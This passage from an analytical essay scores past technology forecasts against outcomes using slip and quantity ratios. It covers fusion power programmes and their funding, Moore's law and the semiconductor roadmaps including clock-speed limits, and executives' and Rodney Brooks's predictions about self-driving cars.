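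This was a target set by legislators, who were then more optimistic than the people running the programme. The Department of Energy, which by then ran it, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). By 1984 its officials were saying that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, or between 2024 and 2034.

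### The missing money

The funding never came. Here are the Logic III budgets for selected years beside what Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion, with Rowberg's figures converted to 1978 prices:

| Fiscal year | Logic III ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1981 | 648 | 298 | 46% |
| 1985 | 686 | 273 | 40% |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 | 23% |
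| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 | 16% |

Between 1978 and 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion of the $15.5 billion in the plan, or 29%. From 1980 it got less each year than even Logic II required. The new law called for funding to double between 1980 and 1987, but it fell by about a third.

Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, argues from this gap that politicians, not physics, stopped fusion. He points out in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the government never carried out the 1980 law and built no major machine to follow the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. In 1990 an expert panel recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, assuming the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress cut it to $244 million instead.

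This defence is a good one for the 1976 plan, because ERDA stated its funding condition in advance, quantified it, and described what would happen if the money didn't come. Under the rule for conditional forecasts, the plan's 1998 date is neither right nor wrong. But the defence does not cover Bhabha or Rose, whose recorded forecasts had no budget attached.

It also cannot show that the money would have been enough. Congress did pay for TFTR, a step that started up in 1982, only about a year late. Scientists had expected it to reach break-even, but it never did. By 1999, no large tokamak using deuterium and tritium had produced more than about 0.6 units of fusion power for each unit of heating power, while a power station needs more than 10.

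Later projects that had funding slipped further. In 2004, NIF was expected to ignite a fuel pellet in about 2010. It succeeded in December 2022, a slip ratio of 3. ITER is a very large tokamak that 35 countries are building in France. According to *What's fueling the commercial fusion hype?* (Gilinsky, 2024), it began in 2006 and was due to be finished in 2016 for $6 billion. By 2024 the estimated cost was about $22 billion, and that year the project moved the start of research to 2034. If that date holds, the slip ratio will be 2.8. Two troubled projects are a small sample, and critics of fusion like to cite them. Still, if a fully funded Logic III had slipped as much, its demonstration reactor would have arrived around 2040 instead of 1998.

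Even with the money, ERDA's plan might not have led to commercial fusion power, because it favoured the tokamak. Robert Hirsch, who started the planning in 1975, wrote forty years later that tokamak power would almost certainly fail commercially (reported by Fumento, 2017, in *State of the Union*). He had not given up on fusion, but thought it would require a different design.

The budget cuts depended partly on the physics. Rowberg thinks Congress changed its attitude in the late 1980s, when it became clear that a commercial plant was at least several decades away. Energy had also become less of a political worry after the crises of the 1970s. Lack of money delayed fusion, which in turn made money harder to get. Neither the funding nor the physics fully explains the delay, so anyone forecasting when fusion would arrive had to forecast the budget too.

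### What scientists expected, from 1985 to 2022

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022 and recorded how far away each one placed a demonstration plant that sends power to the grid or the first commercial plant. They then fitted a straight line and a curve to the estimates for each milestone. They concluded that scientists had put fusion 19.3 years away three decades earlier, 28.3 years away two decades earlier and 27.8 years away one decade earlier, and now put it 17.8 years away. They said that the joke was wrong and that progress was accelerating.

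The evidence for this is weak because neither straight-line trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones). If there were no trend at all, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about once in five or six tries. The article's table also shows the expected wait falling by 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial plants, but one sentence of the text swaps the two figures.

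The curves pass the usual tests of significance, but they depend on which statements are counted as forecasts. Takeda and colleagues included repetitions of the joke, reasoning that writers who repeat a number probably believe it. By a count of their table, 13 of the 46 entries are versions of the joke, including 11 of the 26 entries for commercial plants. One comes from a book meant to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, yet they counted it as a forecast of 50 years. Another comes from a student thesis, *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program* (Merriman, 2015), which opens by remarking that fusion has been "forty years away" since the 1950s. The number in the joke has also fallen, from 50 in the entries of 1996 to 2011, to 40 in 2014 and 2015, and to 30 from 2018. Some of the apparent rise in confidence therefore comes from a change in how people tell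 the joke.

The 19.3-year figure has a different problem. It fits the curve for demonstration plants, but the table has only one entry for such plants from before 2000.

Even if we accept all four figures, the wait for fusion has shrunk too slowly to be on schedule, which would require it to fall by a full year every year. At 0.25 years per year, the expected date recedes by seven and a half years per decade. Adding each wait to the year it refers to gives expected dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The first has passed without a plant. The expected date then moved back by almost 30 years in two decades and didn't change between 2012 and 2022. That last decade is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is only one decade, and nobody can yet check the 2040 date.

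Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws a different rule from his 60 years in the field: the promised wait has tended to equal the time already spent. After ten years of research, a reactor was said to be ten years away, and after 30 years it was said to be 30 years away. This is one physicist's recollection, but the official American dates roughly fit it. The programme began in 1951. The expected wait was 22 years in the 1976 plan, after 25 years of work, and 35 years in 1990, after 39 years. Turchi adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Repeated missed dates are therefore a reason to distrust the next date, but they don't prove that the technology will never work.

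### Private companies

Since about 2010, private companies have announced earlier dates than governments have. In 2014 the aerospace firm Lockheed Martin said it would build a test version of a compact reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational machine within ten. By 2017, according to Fumento, the company had done little more than an experiment in confining plasma. It had not built a reactor by 2024, when the operational machine was due.

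Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In 2021 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told *Nature* that SPARC would be running by the end of 2025. The company missed that date, and at the start of 2026 it was aiming for 2027. If it meets the new date, the slip ratio will be between about 1.3 and 1.5, which is small by the standards of fusion. Mumgaard also called SPARC the first fusion machine that would make net energy. A reader commenting on Gilinsky's article objected that this compares the fusion power with the heat put into the plasma and leaves out the electricity needed to run the machine. SPARC could therefore make net energy in this sense without producing any usable power. The same distinction matters for NIF, where the fusion energy in 2022 was about 1% of the energy used to produce the laser beams.

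In 2021 Helion, a company in Washington State, set itself a harder goal, saying that its next machine, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. It finished building Polaris only at the end of that year, and 2025 also passed without net electricity. In 2023 the company agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant due to start up in 2028, with financial penalties if it fails. The penalties are some evidence that Helion believes the date, but General Electric also believed the fixed prices it offered for reactors in the 1960s, and they proved too low.

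Most fusion companies have predicted later dates. In a 2022 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, the industry's trade body, about three in four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Investors had by then put billions of dollars into fusion companies, and former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz took $5 billion of private money as a sign that somebody must think fusion had a good chance. Gilinsky calls this reasoning circular, because the investors presumably got their confidence from the physicists' claims.

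By December 2026 no private company had sold electricity from fusion. Three of the company dates above have passed, and all three were too early. They were among the boldest in the industry, though, and the survey's more typical dates cannot be checked for years.

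## Semiconductors: Moore's law and the industry roadmaps

People who trust the dates technology leaders predict usually cite chipmaking. Chip companies have published forecasts since the 1960s and, unlike fusion developers, have had better products to sell every few years.

### Moore's two forecasts

The best-known forecast came from Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that by 1975 an integrated circuit, or chip, would hold 65,000 components, such as transistors, on one piece of silicon. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but also makes a defect more likely, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year,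 and Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years.

Moore later assessed his own forecast in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). The most complex chip on the market in 1975 had about 32,000 components, about half as many as he had forecast, which gives a quantity ratio of 2. The number of components had doubled nine times instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

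When a quantity grows this fast, falling short of a forecast by a factor of 2 means only a short delay. At the pace of the following years, chips reached 65,000 components in about 1977, a slip ratio of 1.2. The 1974 forecast of American nuclear capacity in 1980 also had a quantity ratio of 2, but the country had still not reached the forecast capacity in 2000, so that forecast's slip ratio is above 4.

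*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) revised Moore's forecast and split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three causes. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines had made room for 32 times as many components in a given area, which together explained a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, such as squeezing out the empty space between components. The newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had almost no empty space left, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components would double only every two years, which still meant several million on a chip by 1985.

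Moore correctly predicted that growth would slow, but the slowdown began in 1975 instead of around 1980. His curve reaches about six million components in 1985. The slower growth gives between one and two million, depending on whether the count doubled every two years or every 1.7 years, as his own breakdown implied. His quantity ratio was therefore between 3 and 6, and his slip ratio between about 1.3 and 1.5.

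Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, explains the mistake by saying that he "knew too much" about Intel's coming products. Intel had a CCD memory nearly ready with several times the capacity of the one on sale, and was working on a still larger one. He therefore allowed five more years of annual doubling, although he had calculated that the slowdown was due. Engineers then discovered that radiation from the packaging erased stored data, and Intel dropped CCD memories.

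Some other chip executives of the time made forecasts that the industry met or exceeded. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year (a gate is a small circuit that carries out one logical step). The prediction impressed Moore at the time, but he later called it a ridiculously large underestimate. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. Moore and his colleagues thought this was absurd, but the industry achieved it.

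Moore's law is harder to score after 1975 because people use the name for several different forecasts. The usual version is a doubling every 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American (*Gordon E. Moore*) that he had never given that figure. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, every 18 months by about 100, and every 24 months by 32.

Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks accurate partly because people revised it whenever the industry changed. He also points out that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore left out products that fell well short of what was technically possible. But the later record doesn't depend on that graph. Mollick measured 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months.

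### How the roadmaps were made

In the 1990s the industry began to forecast collectively. The US Semiconductor Industry Association produced the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Each edition covered about the next 15 years.

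*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how the first edition was produced. Committees circulated a draft, and in November 1992 Moore chaired a three-day meeting in Texas of about 200 people from companies, universities and government. They split into 11 groups on subjects such as wiring, packaging and lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light). The groups worked out what each field would have to deliver, compared their plans and argued until they agreed. For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but they could not agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the assumption.

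By 2001 the process involved 839 experts, more than half of them from chipmakers, according to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001). That edition also defines the technology node, the generation of manufacturing technology by which the industry counts its progress. Each node is named for half the distance between neighbouring parallel lines on a memory chip. This length shrinks to about 0.7 times its previous value from one node to the next, so a component takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and twice as many fit on a chip. A node arrives when one company is shipping 10,000 chips a month and a second has followed within three months. The dates therefore apply to the leading companies, and other factories may follow years later.

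The numbers in the roadmaps were partly forecasts and partly targets. The 2001 edition calls them best current estimates, but it also describes the exercise as a challenge to identify what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. The central committee set the main figures partly to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

Suppliers used the roadmap's dates to plan when their machines and materials had to be ready, while chipmakers tried to beat those dates. Moore recalled that once companies realised a new generation was arriving every three years, they started releasing one every two years to get ahead of their competitors. He called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, an effect that also occurs in other industries.

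The industry had no known way to meet some of the targets, and the roadmap's editors coloured these red in the tables. The 2001 edition warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to assume that every number was sure to come true. Scoring the roadmaps as plain forecasts ignores that warning, but we can still ask which targets the industry hit.

### Smaller features, ahead of schedule

The industry beat its schedule for shrinking components. This table compares the 1992 roadmap with the production dates in the 2001 edition. The 1992 schedule has no entry for 0.13 microns, so the last row interpolates between its dates for 0.18 and 0.12. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, and a nanometre, or nm, is a thousandth of a micron.)

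| Feature size (microns) | Scheduled in 1992 | In production | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1995 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 | 0.8 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 | 0.8 |
| 0.13 | about 2003 | 2001 | 0.8 |

The roadmaps repeated this error because their editors kept expecting a slowdown. Nodes had been arriving every two years since 1995, but the 1999 edition went back to forecasting three-year intervals. A year later, its update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, moved the 130 nm node from 2002 to 2001. The 2001 edition then forecast three-year intervals again, through the 22 nm node in 2016.

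Intel was selling processors that it called 22 nm in 2012. By then, however, manufacturers no longer based node names on measured lengths, so the comparison exaggerates how early Intel was. Still, chipmakers usually brought new nodes into production sooner than the ITRS expected, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) also concludes.

Other forecasts in the 1992 roadmap erred in the opposite direction. It forecast that a memory chip in 2001 would hold one gigabit and cover 500 square millimetres. The 2001 edition lists the chip then in volume production at about half a gigabit and 127 square millimetres. The forecast was about twice the actual figure for memory per chip and four times the actual figure for chip area, but only half the actual figure for memory per unit of area. Part of the difference may come from timing, since the 1992 dates are mostly for the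 start of production. Engineers packed memory more tightly than the roadmap required, and manufacturers used the improvement to make small, cheap chips instead of large ones.

### The red brick wall

The 1999 roadmap also warned that a "red brick wall" of unsolved problems, named after the red cells, could block further shrinking by 2005, at around 100 nm. The 2001 edition said the industry might reach it as early as 2003. But shrinking continued, and Moore's 2006 chapter describes 90 nm chips as entering production.

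This forecast was conditional, because the wall would stop progress only if nobody found solutions. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) alternatively defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research. Chipmakers had the money and a strong reason to spend it, since a company that fell a generation behind would have worse products and higher costs than its rivals.

Some of the solutions took longer than the roadmap predicted. The 2001 edition estimated that low-power chips would need a new insulating material in their transistors by around 2005. Intel first sold chips with such a material in 2007, a slip ratio of 1.5. The same edition said that new transistor shapes might enter production by about 2007. One was the FinFET, in which current flows through a raised fin of silicon. Intel introduced its version in 2012, a slip ratio of 1.8. In the meantime, engineers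 used other methods, such as stretching or compressing the silicon to help current flow. The roadmap was better at predicting that chips would keep shrinking than at predicting when each invention would be ready.

### The clock speeds that never came

The largest error was in clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The 2001 roadmap forecast that the fastest chips would go from 1.7 GHz that year to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The fastest commercial processors of 2016 ran at about 5 GHz, so the quantity ratio for that year is about 6.

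At least one executive was bolder than the roadmap. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 GHz by 2010. In 2010, processors for personal computers were still below 4 GHz, so his quantity ratio was about 8. Even so, his forecast was below the trend. Clock speeds had been doubling nearly every 18 months, and at that rate the roadmap's 1.7 GHz in 2001 would have become more than 100 GHz by 2010. Gelsinger seems to have expected a slowdown but badly underestimated it.

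Clock speeds had risen for so long because smaller transistors could switch faster without producing more heat per square millimetre of chip. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues set out the rule, now called Dennard scaling, in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 times their former values. The transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and the frequency. The capacitance falls to 0.7 times its former value and the square of the voltage to 0.49 times, while the frequency can rise to 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. The transistor therefore uses 0.49 times as much power as before and takes up 0.49 times the area, so the chip runs 1.4 times as fast with no more heat per square millimetre. Moore had noticed the same advantage in his 1965 article, though he did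 not work out the rule.

The rule depends on lowering the voltage, and leakage current eventually prevented this. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, but as the threshold falls, the current that leaks through when the transistor is off grows exponentially. Current also leaked through the insulating layer, which at 90 nm was only a couple of molecules thick.

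If engineers keep the voltage constant, the same multiplication gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every node. Customers would not pay for the cooling this would have required. Chipmakers therefore held the clock speed down and used the extra transistors mainly to put several processors on one chip.

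The forecasts changed slowly. Until 2000 the roadmaps assumed that frequency would double with each node. A factor of 1.4 came from faster transistors, and another 1.4 came from dividing the work into shorter steps, which cannot continue indefinitely. The 2001 edition acknowledged that limit, and later editions relied on faster transistors alone, for growth of about 17% a year. The 2007 edition added a limit on a chip's total power and cut the forecast growth rate to about 8%. The 2011 edition cut it to about 4%.

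The 2007 edition started from a frequency of 4.7 GHz in that year. Here is what each growth rate would have produced by 2022, compared with the 5.8 GHz peak speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2022:

| Edition | Growth per year | Frequency in 2022 (GHz) | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 17% | 50 | 9 |
| 2007 | 8% | 15 | 2.6 |
| 2011 | 4% | 8.5 | 1.5 |

This is only an illustration, because the 2011 edition used a different starting point and partly changed what it measured. But even the lowest rate was too high. Intel had a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and growth from there to 5.8 GHz in 2022 averaged only 2.4% a year.

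### Did the industry see it coming?

Sebastian Nickel investigated whether the industry had foreseen the frequency limit and found that engineers had understood the underlying problem for decades. Dennard's 1974 paper said that leakage below the threshold voltage would not shrink along with everything else. In 1995, Dennard and two colleagues explained the problem in more detail and judged that it would stay manageable until 2004, which was about when clock speeds stalled. That same year, a standard chip design textbook warned that power consumption was becoming the dominant concern and that no new technology was in sight to relieve it.

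Intel's managers had also heard the warning before Gelsinger made his 30 GHz forecast in 2002. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, presented a graph at a conference of the heat that successive processors produced per unit of area. The graph also marked the levels for a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

Nickel could not tell why the roadmaps had kept their high frequencies until 2007. The forecasters might have failed to foresee the limit, or they might have kept an ambitious target until they had to admit defeat. He asked several people in the industry, and most gave technical reasons why the scaling had stopped. Only Dennard addressed the question, saying that he could not comment on how much had been wishful thinking and that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

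That answer may explain how well-informed people could publish such numbers. Engineers had overcome one supposed limit after another, so an unsolved problem did not seem like a reason to lower a target. This policy worked for component size, where money and ingenuity kept producing solutions. It failed for clock speed, because faster chips would have run too hot however well the industry coordinated. The roadmap's errors are partly excusable because its numbers were targets, but that excuse does not apply to Gelsinger, who gave his figures as what he expected by 2010.

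### Late machines and late wafers

Some of the industry's tools also arrived late. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuits with light of about 13 nm in wavelength, compared with 193 nm for the machines before it, so it can draw finer lines. No material is fully transparent to this light, so the machines have to use mirrors, which also absorb much of it. Moore described a design with more than 30 reflections, each keeping 60 to 70% of the light, which would have left less than one part in 40,000.

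At a 2014 conference, an executive of the equipment maker Applied Materials recalled a 2002 presentation on EUV as the next big thing. Its expected arrival had kept slipping since then. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019, about 17 years after the presentation. The recollection doesn't include a forecast year, so we can't calculate a slip ratio.

The 2001 roadmap did give a date for larger wafers. A larger wafer yields more chips each time it goes through the factory, and the industry was then moving from wafers 200 mm across to 300 mm. The roadmap expected it to need the next size, 450 mm, in 2013. By late 2026, no factory was producing chips in volume on 450 mm wafers, so the slip ratio is at least 2 and still rising. The obstacle was largely economic. Speakers at the 2014 conference said that 80% of the cost of processing a wafer came from tools that work through it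 area by area, and these tools save little when the wafer is bigger. (Moore's 1975 article had said that wafers could be expected to keep growing at their existing rate. A colleague later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000.)

Nodes eventually slipped too. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then head of Intel, said the company's first 10 nm processors would arrive in the second half of 2017. Intel shipped a few in 2018 but did not sell them in volume until 2019, which gives a slip ratio between 1.7 and 2. The delay allowed its Taiwanese rival TSMC to overtake Intel, which had led the industry for decades.

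### Forecasts that progress would stop

Forecasters have also predicted the end of Moore's law many times. Semiconductor Engineering cites research by Rebecca Henderson, who found people predicting the end of optical lithography as early as 1977. Chipmakers were still using optical lithography in 2014, although Mollick reports that the industry had expected it to become useless by the mid-1980s and that some firms had developed expensive replacements.

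Moore also made pessimistic forecasts. Around 1959 he concluded that no chips would work on wafers more than three-quarters of an inch across because the silicon deteriorated so quickly. The industry now uses wafers 16 times as wide. In 1995 he wrote that he had no idea what would happen beyond 0.18 microns and could not see conventional optics going any further. Six years later, 0.13 micron chips were in production.

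As with fusion, this record is bound to look one-sided, since no forecast that progress will end can come true while chips keep improving. Still, the failed forecasts show that experts often assumed a problem had no solution because they could not see one.

The ITRS has ended. According to *Looking to the Future*, a trade article about the last planned edition, the media took some of its predictions as a sign that Moore's law was truly over, and attention turned to improving chips by means other than shrinking them beyond 7 nm. The engineering society IEEE produces the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which covers whole systems as well as chips. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) contains a chart headed "Moore's Law continues unabated" and another on the industry's "unrealistic node nomenclature".

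The second chart concerns node names, which make current forecasts hard to score. Names such as "5 nm" no longer give the size of anything on the chip, so a company can release a new node on schedule with a smaller improvement than the name implies. A fair test of today's roadmaps would have to compare measured quantities, such as transistors per square millimetre.

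## Self-driving cars: executives' dates and what was on the road

The chip roadmaps gave lengths and frequencies that anyone could later measure. Executives who forecast self-driving cars usually gave only a year, without saying how much of the driving the car would do, where, or who could use it. Depending on those details, the same forecast can be early, a few years late or still unfulfilled.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and only levels 2, 4 and 5 are used for scoring here. A level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver within a set area and in suitable weather, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, notes that nobody claims to have reached level 5. He also thinks today's robotaxis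 (taxis with no driver on board) fall somewhat short of level 4, because they rely on instructions from remote staff when they get stuck. Such cars still count as driverless in the slip ratios below, which is more generous to the executives than Brooks is.

### What the companies promised

This table counts each forecast as running to the end of the period it named. If the event has not happened, the ratio uses December 2026 as the end date and is a lower limit.

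| Forecast | Years allowed | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | 5 | Public driverless rides near Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Nissan, August 2013: several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | 7.3 | None on sale | at least 1.8 |
| Ford, August 2016: level 4 cars without steering wheels, in a ride service in 2021 | 5.4 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 | at least 1.9 |
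| Lyft, September 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | 5 | People still drive most of them | at least 2.0 |
| General Motors, November 2017: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | 2.1 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022, never at scale | 2.2 for the first rides |
| Tesla, April 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | 1.7 | First rides in June 2025, with a monitor on board | 3.6 for the first rides |

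Nissan, Ford and General Motors were announcing plans for their own products, so their dates were partly targets. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Lyft's president John Zimmer were making predictions, and they missed by about as much.

People remember these forecasts partly because they failed. A list of 20 predictions by major executives, which Brooks has shown since 2017, is a better sample because he chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. He picked them to illustrate hype, so they were probably bolder than average, and the errors were not independent because the companies were watching each other. Still, if some of the industry's forecasts had been too cautious and others too optimistic, a few of the 18 should have come true.

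Some in the industry were more cautious. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who still led Google's programme, told a conference in Texas that the wait for self-driving cars might be three years or thirty. He correctly expected them to come first to places with good weather and easy roads.

The score for Brin's forecast depends heavily on which event counts as fulfilling it. A blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car in October 2015, three years after Brin spoke. That gives a slip ratio of 0.6, meaning the event came sooner than Brin forecast. The ratio is 1.6 for a service that anyone in one area could use, which best fits Brin's phrase "ordinary people." Google's project, which became Waymo, expanded from five American cities to more than ten during 2026, and the ratio for service in ten cities is about 2.7. Driverless rides or cars are still not available to everyone who wants one,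 so the ratio for general availability has passed 2.8 and is still rising.

Forecasts of quantity did worse. In March 2018 Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. According to Brooks, it had 1,500 of them in May 2025 and had stopped taking deliveries. The 20,000 was a maximum, as was the minivan figure from the same year, but Waymo's whole fleet in late 2026 was still less than a quarter of that size.

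### Musk's moving date

Nearly every year since 2015, Musk has forecast that Teslas would soon drive themselves with nobody watching the road. In December 2026, owners still could not use their cars that way.

| Said in | Forecast | Months allowed | Slip ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy, technically, in about three years | 36 | 3.7 |
| May 2017 | Sleeping at the wheel in about two years | 24 | 4.8 |
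| November 2018 | Full self-driving next year | 14 | 6.9 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of level 5 this year | 6 | 12.8 |
| January 2021 | More reliable than a human this year | 11 | 6.4 |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 later this year | 6 | 6.8 |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised personal use in some areas this year | 5 | 3.2 |

The newest date comes from Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who told investors in October 2026 to expect unsupervised driving in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Over eleven years, the promised date has moved back by about eight and a half years, from late 2018 to the spring of 2027. The expected date of fusion power moved back at almost the same pace.

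This drift is more informative than the individual ratios. Musk's July 2020 forecast has the worst ratio because he allowed only six months, even though the event was closer than in 2015. Tripling his six months would still have given a date that was too early, in early 2022. The seven rows are also closer to one repeated error than to seven independent ones, since Musk seems to have believed throughout that the hard part was nearly over.

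Musk said in 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and Fortune (2024) notes that he has acknowledged being optimistic about timing. In September 2024 a judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over his statements, accepting Tesla's argument that they were "puffery", the legal term for vague corporate optimism.

Musk's forecasts of a Tesla taxi service have a more mixed record. In April 2019 he expected customers' cars, running new software, to provide over a million robotaxis the following year. He said that every car Tesla was then building had "everything necessary for full self driving", according to Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019). Tesla has since conceded that the computer it introduced that spring cannot support unsupervised driving. Lambert reports that on the October 2026 call, Tesla skipped a question about whether owners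 would get a free replacement.

His later dates for starting the service were much more accurate. In July 2024 he said the technology would be good enough for a robotaxi service within the next year (Axios, *Tesla's robotaxi plan faces many unanswered questions*, 2024). In April 2025 he promised paid rides in Austin that June, starting with 10 to 20 cars, and service in several cities by the second half of 2026 (Mathews, 2025). The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, but each had a monitor, an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. A few cars began carrying passengers without a monitor in January 2026. If "good enough" means no monitor, the 2024 forecast was only weeks late. By November 2026 Tesla was running driverless cars in eight areas of Texas and Florida, so his forecast of service in several cities came true.

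Musk was still far too optimistic about how fast the service would grow. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. The next month he spoke of doubling the fleet, which Brooks estimated would mean about 60 cars. In January 2026 Musk expected the service to reach "dozens" of major cities by the end of the year. Seth Goldstein, a stock analyst at Morningstar, had made a more accurate forecast with less information. In 2024 he told Fortune that Tesla could start a small paid service in 2025, but that he doubted it would be extensive.

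Tesla therefore offers two products in late 2026. Private owners can subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a level 2 system despite its name. Passengers in parts of some cities can hail a robotaxi, which in Austin and Dallas may be a Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's taxis around San Francisco still have a safety driver. The fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, whereas Musk forecast about a million for 2020. In July 2025 Musk was confident that owners would be able to add their own cars to the fleet in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own*), but in October 2026 Tesla moved this to 2027.

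### A sceptic's forecasts

Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he made his predictions in 2018 because he saw an immense amount of hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Most of the predictions name a year before which something will *not* happen. Such a prediction is easier to get right than an executive's date, because it fails only if the event comes early and counts as a success even if the event never happens.

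| Brooks's forecast, January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists | right |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 | borderline |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026, without the shared use | right |
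| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever the passenger likes | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | too pessimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 13 areas | open |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025 | safe |

Brooks's clearest mistake was forecasting that a self-driving taxi that could stop anywhere was at least 14 years away. He concedes that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early. He does not mark himself wrong outright, because remote staff help the cars and because Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and often fails to drop him at his house. The objection about stops has some merit, but the one about remote staff would rule out every success the industry has had so far. He was too pessimistic by the rule applied to the executives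 here.

Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of sales no earlier than 2027. That forecast will prove correct, but he now calls himself "way too optimistic" about electric cars. A "no earlier than" date can be correct and still be a poor guide if the event happens much later. Only one entry in his self-driving table also has a latest date. He expects a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable district between 2027 and 2031, so that forecast will be wrong if the ban comes either earlier or later.

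He also misjudged Tesla in the latest scorecard, writing in January 2026 that the company was not on a path to a real service and was years away from any realistic deployment of a car without a steering wheel. Eight months later, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin. He was wrong about "years away", although people can disagree about whether a few hundred cars amount to a realistic deployment.

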